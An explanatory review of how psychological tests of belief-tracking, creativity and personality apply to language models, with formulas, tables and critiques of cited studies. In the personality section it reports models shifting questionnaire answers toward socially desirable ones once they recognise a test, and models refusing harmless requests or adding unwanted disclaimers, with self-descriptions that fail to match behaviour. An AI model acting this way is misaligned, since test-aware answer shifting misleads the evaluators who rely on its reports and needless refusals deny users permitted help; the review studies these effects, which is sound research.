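They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A player who notices that the opponent always plays rock should play paper and keep winning. The researchers measured the average regret per round,

regret = (1/T) × Σ (r*_t − r_t)

where T is the number of rounds, r_t is the player's reward in round t, and r*_t is the reward from the best possible play. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The best player wins every round, while one who chooses the three moves equally often averages 0 and has a regret of 1.

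The largest Llama 2 chat model correctly predicted 92 per cent of its opponent's moves but had a regret of 0.86. If it had played the winning reply to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.12. Mixtral, another open model, predicted 97 per cent of moves and had a regret of 0.54, which would have been 0.05 if it had acted on its predictions. A simple program that learned from the outcomes of earlier rounds had a regret of 0.08.

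This clearly shows that a correct prediction need not affect a model's choices. The researchers used separate prompts for predicting and for choosing moves, so the model could not see its prediction when it played. It may also have followed the standard advice to choose the three moves equally often, which is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent. The criticism of tests that only ask questions still holds, but both points suggest that the fault might be easy to reduce by telling a model to predict before it plays.

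The models in this experiment are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, o3, two Gemini models and three others in a simulated house. The agents had access to different rooms, held different private information and could send only a few messages. For example, one agent might put a bowl on a table and another might have to confirm that it was there, which it could do only if it had seen the bowl or received a message about it. The researchers kept only tasks that the agents could complete when every agent had all the information, so that failures would not just reflect trouble moving around the house. At the end, they asked each agent what the others knew.

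On the harder set of tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45 per cent of the questions about other agents' knowledge. The completion score is stricter because it requires three successes, while the question score is an average over single attempts. When both are scored as averages, GPT-5.4 completed 3 per cent of tasks and answered 44 per cent of questions correctly. The gap is still large, but the researchers had generated these tasks mostly from examples that GPT-5.4 and two other models had failed, which partly explains the low completion rates.

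The standard set, which relied somewhat less on past failures, shows no consistent gap. The table gives average success in per cent.

| | Completed the task | Answered questions about beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 |

Only o3 fits the pattern that Riemer and colleagues described. The Gemini models completed tasks more often than they correctly reported what their partners knew, so a question-only test would have underestimated them. Unlike a false-belief story, these tasks also require planning and careful use of messages, and a low score may reflect difficulty with either. Juneja and colleagues examined a sample of failures by hand and traced 93 per cent to poor coordination, such as an agent withholding information its partner needed or sending it to the wrong partner. Neither these results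 nor Ullman's results for GPT-3.5 show how current models would answer his altered stories.

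## How creative are models on tests designed for people?

Creativity tests have no correct answers, unlike tests of analogy and belief-tracking. Psychologists usually define a creative idea as one that is original and also useful or appropriate, and researchers have to choose how to measure each quality.

Most of the tests given to models measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with varied answers to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Test, people list creative uses for an everyday object. In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), they name ten nouns as different from one another as possible. The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking are a longer set of verbal and drawing tasks. One task asks what would happen in a hypothetical situation, such as humans no longer needing sleep. Scores on such tests can cover fluency (the number of answers), flexibility (the number of different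 categories they fall into), originality and elaboration (the amount of detail).

### Scoring a use for a tin can

Stevenson, Smal and colleagues (2022), in *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test*, asked students and GPT-3 for creative uses for a tin can. One student's list included a knife, a rattle and a reminder of Andy Warhol. One of GPT-3's lists included a herb garden, a wind chime and a night light. Two trained raters, who did not know which answers came from GPT-3, scored each use from 1 to 5 for originality, usefulness and surprise.

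Software can score originality without raters. It represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector), much as word2vec does, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The semantic distance between two vectors u and v is

distance = 1 − cos(u, v)

where the cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the Alternative Uses Test, u stands for the object and v for the answer. The DAT score is 100 times the average distance over all pairs of words. If "cat" and "dog" had a cosine of 0.8, and "quasar" had a cosine of 0.1 with each of them, the three distances would be 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the score would be 67.

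Longer answers can inflate this measure. Suppose the software averages the vectors of the words in an answer, and the vector for "fork" is (1, 0). If "eating pasta" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), its distance from "fork" is 0.2. Adding "in a moonlit garden", with a vector of (0, 1), moves the average to (0.4, 0.8) and raises the distance to 0.55, although the proposed use is the same. Extra words about cutlery would lower it. Detail may also sway human raters. *Let Me Tell You a Story*, by Orwig and Schacter, describes a study in which very short stories with more perceptual detail got higher ratings for originality and imagination. To limit such effects, *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) asks models for phrases of one to five words and puts each into the same sentence before measuring distance.

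### GPT-3 trailed people and GPT-4 beat them

Stevenson and colleagues found that the students' answers were more original and slightly more surprising, but GPT-3's were more useful. The gap in usefulness was about three times the gap in originality. For both the students and GPT-3, more original uses tended to be less useful, so GPT-3 may have done worse on originality partly because it favoured practical ideas.

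Two years later, *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) reported the opposite result for originality, though the two studies differed in several ways. GPT-4 scored higher than people on the Alternative Uses Test, the DAT and the Torrance task about imagined consequences.

| | Stevenson and colleagues | Hubert and colleagues |
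|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
| People | 42 psychology students in Amsterdam | 151 adults in the United States, paid online |
| Objects | Book, fork, tin can | Fork, rope |
| Time for people | 2 minutes per object | 3 minutes per object |
| Instructions | Brief for people, optimised for GPT-3 | Nearly the same for both |
| Originality | Two raters and semantic distance | Semantic distance only |
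| Usefulness | Two raters | Not measured |

The choice between raters and software does not explain the reversal by itself, because Stevenson and colleagues used both and people did better on both. The instructions don't explain it either, because they should have helped GPT-3. Stevenson and colleagues had tried out prompts to find one that suited GPT-3, while the students were told only to think of as many creative uses as possible.

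The number of answers was not the cause either, because Hubert and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance how many to give. If one person listed six uses, the matching GPT-4 session had to list six. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners in Creative Thinking Research*, incorrectly write that GPT-4 produced a large number of answers and the researchers then cut them down to match people's.

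Answer length could account for some of GPT-4's lead. Its uses averaged 15.5 words, against 3.4 for people's, and its imagined consequences averaged 38.7 words, against 5.5. Hubert and colleagues measured elaboration by counting words, so GPT-4's higher elaboration score shows mainly that it wrote more. Its lead in semantic distance also varied by object. The lead was 0.05 for the fork (0.84 against 0.79) and 0.11 for the rope (0.79 against 0.68), so people's uses for a fork scored as high as GPT-4's uses for a rope.

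The human samples may also have differed in ability or effort. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, a later replication of another comparison, found that people do better against AI with more time and better instructions. Still, the change of model is the most likely main cause, since GPT-4 also did well in studies with other tasks and scoring. Guzik, Byrge and Gilde gave it the Torrance tests, and the tests' publisher scored its answers. The researchers report on PsyPost (2023) that GPT-4 ranked in the top 1 per cent for originality, on prompts it could not have found online. To settle the question, researchers would have to give GPT-3, GPT-4 and one group of people the same objects, limit the length of their answers and have the same raters score them all.

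Tang and Kejriwal conclude from their review that models lack originality when asked for new uses of familiar objects but show promise in creative writing. GPT-3's result fits this conclusion, but GPT-4's, which the review also reports, does not. (The review's table also wrongly lists Hubert and colleagues as having used the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.) An experiment by Yiu and colleagues, which the review describes, better supports the claim about objects. Participants had to achieve a goal without the usual tool, and models were much worse than adults and children at choosing an unfamiliar object that would work.

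### Random words beat every model

The DAT needs no raters and takes people about two minutes, so researchers can use it on a very large scale. People's scores on it also correlate with their scores on other creativity tests, which is evidence that the DAT is valid for people.

The evidence for models is weaker. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) compared current models' lists with lists of ten nouns drawn at random from a database of English words. It scored both with a newer kind of word vector, because the usual kind can exaggerate the distance of rare words. No model family beat the random lists at any temperature. A high DAT score therefore does not require creativity, or even an understanding of the task.

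Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, asked models for any ten words and then for ten words as different as possible. Every model scored higher with the second instruction, so the models were responding to the task rather than choosing words at random. But the DAT measures only novelty, and people usually call an idea creative only if it also suits its purpose.

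Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue word that all ten words had to relate to. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller model families often did best on this version, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and produced less varied words. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that post-training makes answers more appropriate but less novel, though they did not test this.

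### Comparisons with up to 100,000 people

GPT-4's rank on the DAT depends heavily on the people it is compared with. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that it beat 96 per cent of people. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared it with 100,000 people, and its average of 85.6 at its best temperature setting was higher than the scores of 72 per cent of them. The 151 people tested by Hubert and colleagues averaged 77.0. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) reported an average of 80.9 for 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions. If scores followed a bell curve, 85.6 would be higher than about 92 per cent of the scores in Hubert and colleagues' group and 76 per cent of those in Zhuo, Tong and colleagues' group.

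Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also tested models released up to June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people. On a bell curve, that average lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model could beat three-quarters of people and still score below it. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, another large comparison, found that models were no more creative on average than diverse samples of people, and that people were ahead among the highest scores.

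The Alternative Uses Test gives similar results. Koivisto and Grassini (2023) compared 256 people with three chatbots in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*. The chatbots did better on average, partly because people gave some poor answers, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded the chatbots' best. The title's "outperform" is a little strong, since Huang and colleagues note that the differences between the best scores were not statistically significant.

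Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that ranged in size from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. Each model completed the DAT 700 times. On average, scores were 1.5 points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, after adjusting for differences between model families. A curve with diminishing gains fitted the scores better than a straight line. If the curve's equation counts parameters in billions, as its coefficients suggest, the curve peaks at around 95 billion and then falls.

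That peak is weak evidence that larger models become less creative, because a quadratic curve always has a turning point. Zhuo and colleagues also estimated the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, although the diminishing gains remained when they left those models out. The models also differed in post-training. The study provides no evidence of sharp emergence, but it compared only a straight line with a smooth curve, so it was not designed to find a jump within one model family.

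### Are professional writers the right comparison?

Studies of creative writing have also reached opposite conclusions. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) worked with experts to turn the four Torrance dimensions into 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories. Ten experts then judged 12 stories by professional writers and 36 by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, with three experts reading each story. The professionals' stories passed 84.7 per cent of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. ChatGPT's stories passed 9 per cent, or about one test, and Claude's passed 30 per cent, or about four.

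Orwig and Schacter report no difference in creative quality between stories by people and those by GPT-3 and GPT-4. Each story had to be five sentences long and include three given words, and raters scored it from 1 (very uncreative) to 5 (very creative).

These results are compatible, because a model could write as well as an ordinary participant and much worse than a professional. The stories in the first study averaged 1,400 words, long enough for a weak plot or flat characters to show, and the models were compared with professionals. In the second, the stories were a paragraph long and the human writers were study participants. But the studies also differ in scoring, so we can't tell from them how much length, writers and scoring each contributed to the different results. Having professionals write five-sentence stories and ordinary participants write long ones, with the same experts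 judging both, would help.

The results also depend on who judges the stories. Orwig and Schacter found that AI ratings largely agreed with people's, but when Chakrabarty and colleagues had three models apply their 14 tests, the models' verdicts barely correlated with the experts'. An AI judge that works for one kind of story may therefore be useless for another. Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so neither shows how well current models write.

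Scoring creativity with software also has problems. Divergent semantic integration measures the distance between words in a story, using vectors that take context into account. In one experiment in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)*, Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues (2022) compared seven sets of three cue words. The measure agreed best with people on stories built on "stamp", "letter" and "send", but even there its correlation with the average human rating was 0.61, compared with 0.89 for a single human rater. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used this measure on haikus and film synopses, and people scored higher than GPT-4 on both. However, the human haikus departed further from the traditional subject of nature, which may have raised their scores. The human authors were also probably skilled writers, unlike the general population that took the DAT.

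*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls the usual contrast between humans and machines oversimplified, and separates its human participants into a more creative and a less creative group. In studies of stories, separating participants by writing experience would be just as useful.

### Good answers that resemble one another

A creativity score usually rates a single answer or list, so it does not measure how much a model's answers vary. If a model gave the same excellent list of ten words in 100 separate sessions, its average DAT score would be excellent even though it had produced only ten different words. A hundred people could have a lower average and still produce hundreds of different words.

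The real results show a milder form of this repetition. In the DAT lists collected by Hubert and colleagues, people and GPT-4 gave similar numbers of words in total, but people used 748 different words and GPT-4 used 317. GPT-4's most common word, "elephant", appeared 98 times in its 151 lists, while the most common word among people, "dog", appeared 28 times. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found "microscope" in 70 per cent of GPT-4's lists and "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of GPT-4-turbo's. The most common human word, "car", was in 1.4 per cent of lists.

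Raising the temperature made GPT-4 repeat itself less and also raised its DAT score, so a high score does not depend on repetition. But using several models may add less variety than a user would expect. Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought* describes a study in which models including versions of Gemini, GPT and Llama took several creativity tests. The models' answers were significantly more similar to one another than people's were. One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text.

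In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some writers could ask a model for story ideas before they began. Their stories were on average more novel and more useful than those of writers without this help, but also more like one another. One person who asks a chatbot for an idea may not notice this similarity, but it matters when many people ask.

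## Do personality questionnaires measure anything stable in a model?

Personality questionnaires, like creativity tests, have no correct answers, but the respondent can only rate statements about itself on a short scale, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most personality studies of language models use questionnaires for the Big Five, the traits into which psychologists most often divide personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and cope badly with stress). Two common ones are the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI).

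Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the score for the trait, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed rating from 6, so that a 1 becomes a 5. An anxious person who rates the two statements 5 and 1 scores 5. Someone who agrees strongly with both scores 3, the middle of the scale. Psychologists include reverse-keyed items partly because some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

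### Consistent scores from models playing a part

The best-known evidence that such scores are meaningful comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. Reliability statistics require respondents who differ, so the researchers put one of 50 short self-descriptions before each item, such as one from a person who likes to remodel homes. They also varied the instructions and the answer scale, for a total of 1,250 combinations per model. They presented each item in a separate prompt and took the most probable rating as the model's answer.

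If both questionnaires measure extraversion, their extraversion scores should be more closely related to each other than to the other questionnaire's scores for different traits, such as agreeableness. The table gives the average correlation between matching scales and how far it exceeded the correlations between non-matching scales. The researchers required a difference of at least 0.40.

| Model | Instruction-tuned | Matching scales | Lead over other scales |
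|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | No | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Yes | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Yes | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Models without instruction tuning failed at every size, and among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones generally did better. In these larger models, the scores also correlated with answers to other questionnaires much as they do in people. For example, higher agreeableness scores correlated with lower aggression scores.

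Serapio-García and colleagues then tried to set the models' traits. They described a character with adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent" and qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely", which gave nine levels for each trait. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average correlation between the requested level and the resulting score was at least 0.80. Raising the requested level from lowest to highest increased Flan-PaLM 540B's scores by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. When the researchers set all five traits at once, they had less control over the scores, even with the best models.

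Results from different questionnaires may match only because the questionnaires share the same faults, so researchers also had four models write social media posts as the characters. A program that estimates personality from text then rated the posts. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

This is good evidence that large models can play a character consistently. But the prompts for the questionnaire and the posts both included the description of the character. A model told to be extremely anxious will choose anxious answers and write anxious posts, so the two will correlate whatever the model is like without such a prompt. Even the first set of results depends on differences between the 50 self-descriptions, which show little about whether GPT-4o has a personality of its own that differs from Llama's.

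### Recognising a model by its answers

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, tested nine models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and DeepSeek, without giving them a character to play. Each model answered seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes (157 items in total) five times in English and five times in Chinese.

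Repeated runs of the same model gave similar answers. A program trained on four of the runs could identify which model had produced the fifth with 81 to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 84 per cent when it also used data on which items each model had failed to answer. When the researchers trained it on one language and tested it on the other, accuracy reached 78 per cent at best. The models also had much in common, with most scoring high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and low on dominance and sadism.

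So the answers contain something stable and specific to each model, but it need not be a trait. If one model answered 4 to every item and another answered 2, a program could tell them apart perfectly, although neither set of answers would have anything to do with personality. Shao and colleagues are careful to call what they found "response signatures" rather than traits.

### Separating the trait from the habit

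In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from such habits. They gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were commercial, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude. Each model counted as one respondent and answered every item in a fresh conversation, at temperature 0 and with no character to play.

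Their method assumes that a rating has three parts: the respondent's trait, a response bias that pushes every rating the same way, and noise. Let m be the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait and b the bias. For a forward-keyed item, the expected rating is θ + b. For a reverse-keyed item the trait counts in the opposite direction, so the expected rating is 2m − θ + b. Let F be the average rating on the forward-keyed items and R the average on the reverse-keyed ones, before any recoding. Then

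F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

If a model answers 5 to every item on a five-point scale, F and R are both 5, so its trait score is 3 + 0 = 3 and its bias is 5 − 3 = 2, the largest possible. Its answers give no evidence that it is high or low in the trait. Yet it would get the top score, 5, on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and the lowest, 1, on one with only reverse-keyed items. The table compares this model with two other invented respondents on a neuroticism scale.

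| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias | Score from forward-keyed items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 5 to everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Anxious, with no bias | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Slightly anxious, tends to agree | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

The last two would look identical to a researcher who used only forward-keyed items.

The same reasoning shows what makes a whole group of respondents differ. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and the correlation between F and R will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R will rise together. With enough items for the noise to average out, the share of the variation due to bias is

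share = (1 + ρ)/2

where ρ is the correlation between F and R. Among people, ρ ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism, so bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. Among models, it ranged from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion, and bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent. Five models really did give the same answer to every item. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

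These percentages describe differences between models. If post-training had made all 56 models almost equally agreeable, they would vary little in that trait, and even a modest bias would account for most of the remaining variation. The result therefore casts more doubt on any ranking of models by extraversion or neuroticism than on the claim that models tend to be agreeable.

The size of a model's bias declines slightly with capability. Among the open models, larger ones had slightly less bias on every trait, but none of these correlations (−0.14 to −0.25) was statistically significant. The commercial models had less bias than the open ones, with a median the same as people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average person, who has much less bias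 than any of them. That comparison makes the models look more biased relative to people, because people who tend to agree and people who tend to disagree cancel out in an average.

### How a bias looks like reliability

Psychologists usually check a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to its items rise and fall together. For k items with an average correlation of r between pairs,

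α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, well above the usual minimum of 0.7. But a high alpha does not show why the items correlate. If all the items are forward-keyed, a bias toward high or low ratings shifts all of a model's answers in the same direction, which raises alpha just as a real trait would.

Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments: the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 measures of risk-taking that a separate sample of 1,507 people had completed. Some instruments had no reverse-keyed items, while others were balanced, with half their items reverse-keyed. For models, the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95). Scales that were entirely or almost entirely forward-keyed had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, the items hardly correlated at all, and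 alpha was sometimes negative. The relationship was weaker for people (r = −0.41), whose answers remained consistent on balanced scales.

The 24 measures included choices between two gambles, labelled A and B. A model that tends to choose one letter can appear risk-seeking unless the riskier gamble is labelled A half the time and B the other half.

The pattern held in all ten combinations of prompt and scoring method that the researchers tried, and in both small and large open models, so neither the prompt nor model size explains it. Models misreading the word "not" doesn't explain it either, since leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contained a negation changed little. Reversing the answer scale for every item did not help. Reversing it for only half of the items might, but nobody has tested that.

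The cause of the bias is unknown. A general tendency to please users would make every model agree too much, but some models in this sample leaned towards disagreeing. The study covered only two domains and tested only post-trained models.

### Do the items group as they do for people?

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had found the same bias in three models. Their measure, agree bias, is twice the b in the formulas above. It was about 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Among a million people who had taken the same test online, it was close to zero on average. GPT-4 scored higher than 89 per cent of these people, which is not rare enough to rule out chance.

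Sühr and colleagues also checked whether the Big Five describe models at all. Psychologists arrived at five traits partly because people's answers fall into five groups. Someone who likes parties usually also likes meeting strangers, but may or may not be tidy. Factor analysis finds such groups by looking for items whose answers vary together. The researchers gave the three models 100 characters to play, had each character complete a newer version of the BFI, and looked for the five groups. These are easy to see in people's answers, but no model produced them under any form of the prompt, though GPT-4 came closest.

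High reliability again didn't mean that the answers had the structure the questionnaire assumes. With the items in one conversation, Llama 2's average alpha was 0.94 and people's was 0.87. But a statistical model with a single factor behind each trait fitted Llama 2's answers very badly, at 0.49 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is acceptable. People's answers reached only 0.79 and GPT-4's 0.78, so the simplest version of the theory doesn't fit people well either. When the researchers split each trait into three narrower ones, as the questionnaire's designers had done, the fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4.

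Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, got a similar result with a questionnaire for six traits instead of five. They compared answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. In the human data, the items mostly formed the expected groups. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first group consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from unrelated traits, which suggests that the wording of an item mattered more than its subject. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, so its data could not be analysed in this way.

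Their second questionnaire, on traits such as sadism and entitlement, shows how average scores can mislead. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its scores on that scale also rose with its scores for honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40, compared with −0.33 in people). A respondent is unlikely to become more cruel and more humble at the same time, so the test probably did not measure cruelty in this model.

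A reasonable objection to this study is that a model may be like a single person. The 400 sets of answers would then be one person's answers repeated 400 times, and the small differences between them need not form any groups. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Sühr and colleagues avoided it by using different characters, and Meyer and colleagues by treating each model as one respondent. The objection weakens the evidence from this study, but it is not enough to defend the questionnaires, because all three approaches give results unlike those for people.

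### A shift towards desirable answers

The formulas for trait and bias miss social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A job applicant who wants to appear calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool". F is then low and R is high, so the formulas give a low neuroticism score and no bias.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found this bias by changing how many of a test's 100 questions a model received in one prompt. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 when it received one question at a time to 2.02 when it received 20. Its scores rose on the other four traits, on which people prefer to score high. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a change of that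 size would move someone from the middle to about the 88th percentile.

Increasing the number of questions from one to ten shifted GPT-4's scores by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3's by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Llama 2's by 0.18. Scores shifted more in each company's larger and newer models, so this distortion may grow with capability while the tendency to agree or disagree shrinks.

Salecha and colleagues think that the models recognise a personality test and adjust their answers. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source of five random questions more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test also changed its answers when it received only one question, about as much as asking five questions at once did. This supports their explanation over the alternative that a model gives a few pleasant answers and then keeps giving similar ones.

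Rewording the questions and changing their order made little difference. Reversing all the items reduced the shift by about half, so some of it may have come from a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

None of this shows which of GPT-4's scores is the real one. The answers to single questions are less polished, but no evidence shows that they match the model's behaviour more closely.

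### Does a model act as it describes itself?

Psychologists can check people's questionnaire answers against their behaviour. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) did the same for models in *The Personality Illusion*. They first compared the questionnaire scores of six models before and after post-training. After post-training, the models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and most of their scores varied less between runs.

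The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models tasks that psychologists have linked to particular traits. One task measures risk-taking by asking the model how many of 32 cards it will turn over, knowing that some carry a penalty. Another tests whether the model changes its answer to a moral dilemma when it sees the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. Only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. One model, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, did clearly better than chance, at 82 per cent.

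This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model's associations come from variations in its own answers across a few prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. An extraversion score that hardly varies can't predict much. The experiment with characters is more convincing. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on whether it gave way to the user.

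That seems to contradict Serapio-García and colleagues' study, where the models' social media posts did reflect the characters they were prompted to play. The likely reason for the difference is that a post is another form of self-description. A model prompted to play a cheerful character can put cheerful words into a post, but a prompt to play an agreeable character doesn't specify what that character should decide in a moral dilemma.

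*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with one another, using tasks closer to real use. The models answered established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised people on moral dilemmas.

The questionnaire scores were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the items, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) had already proposed that a self-assessment test must pass this second check to be reliable. The scores also did not match the models' behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so models that rejected prejudiced statements more firmly tended to show more bias in their letters or recommendations.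 Post-training may teach models to reject openly sexist statements without changing the words they choose for a woman's reference letter. That would explain a correlation near zero, but not a negative one.

### A questionnaire written for models

These failures could mean that the tests ask chatbots about things they don't do, such as going to parties. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 new items about what models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times.

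The answers to the 240 items in the usual rating format formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These groups did not correspond to the Big Five. The new questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal standards, with every alpha at least 0.93 and the same groups appearing in both halves of the data.

Contreras then collected 100 ordinary replies from each model to requests that gave it a chance to be, for example, cautious or long-winded. A total of 151 people rated a sample of these replies on the same five qualities. The table shows how well the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings, and how reliable the ratings were.

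| Quality | Correlation of self-description with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Unreliable ratings limit how high a correlation can go. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.31, even a perfect measure of the models would correlate with them at only about 0.56 (√0.31). The correlation for verbosity is fairly close to that limit, but the one for guardedness is not, even though raters agreed most about guardedness. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average.

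Even the result for verbosity is uncertain. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance. The verbosity scale also kept few reverse-keyed items, so bias may have affected the result. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer replies.

The experiment rules out human vocabulary as the cause, but the rating format remains a possible cause. Contreras also wrote items that describe a situation and offer four courses of action. Models that ranked high on a quality in the rating items did not rank high on it in the situational items. For a model, rating a statement about itself may be a different task from answering a user.

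Contreras also had three AI models judge the replies. For responsiveness, the tested models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) and comes from a single test. If it holds up, developers who check a questionnaire only against AI judges could conclude that it works when people's ratings would suggest otherwise.

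### Is a profile useful anyway?

One reply is that a score does not have to reveal an inner trait to be useful. Ye and colleagues define a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern in its responses, and make no claim about a psychological state behind it. On this view, a profile is useful if it helps predict what the model will do. Employers use tests this way, and few would care why a questionnaire identified punctual staff as long as it did.

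The reply is sound in principle and sets a test that a questionnaire could pass, but the successes so far are narrow. When a model is told to play a character, its scores predict the tone of its writing, so a questionnaire is a reasonable check that the instruction has worked. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) uses the IPIP-NEO to confirm that its prompts have shifted the intended traits before it examines their effects on the models' capabilities and safety. The prompt causes the changes in behaviour in that case, and the score only confirms that the prompt has taken effect.

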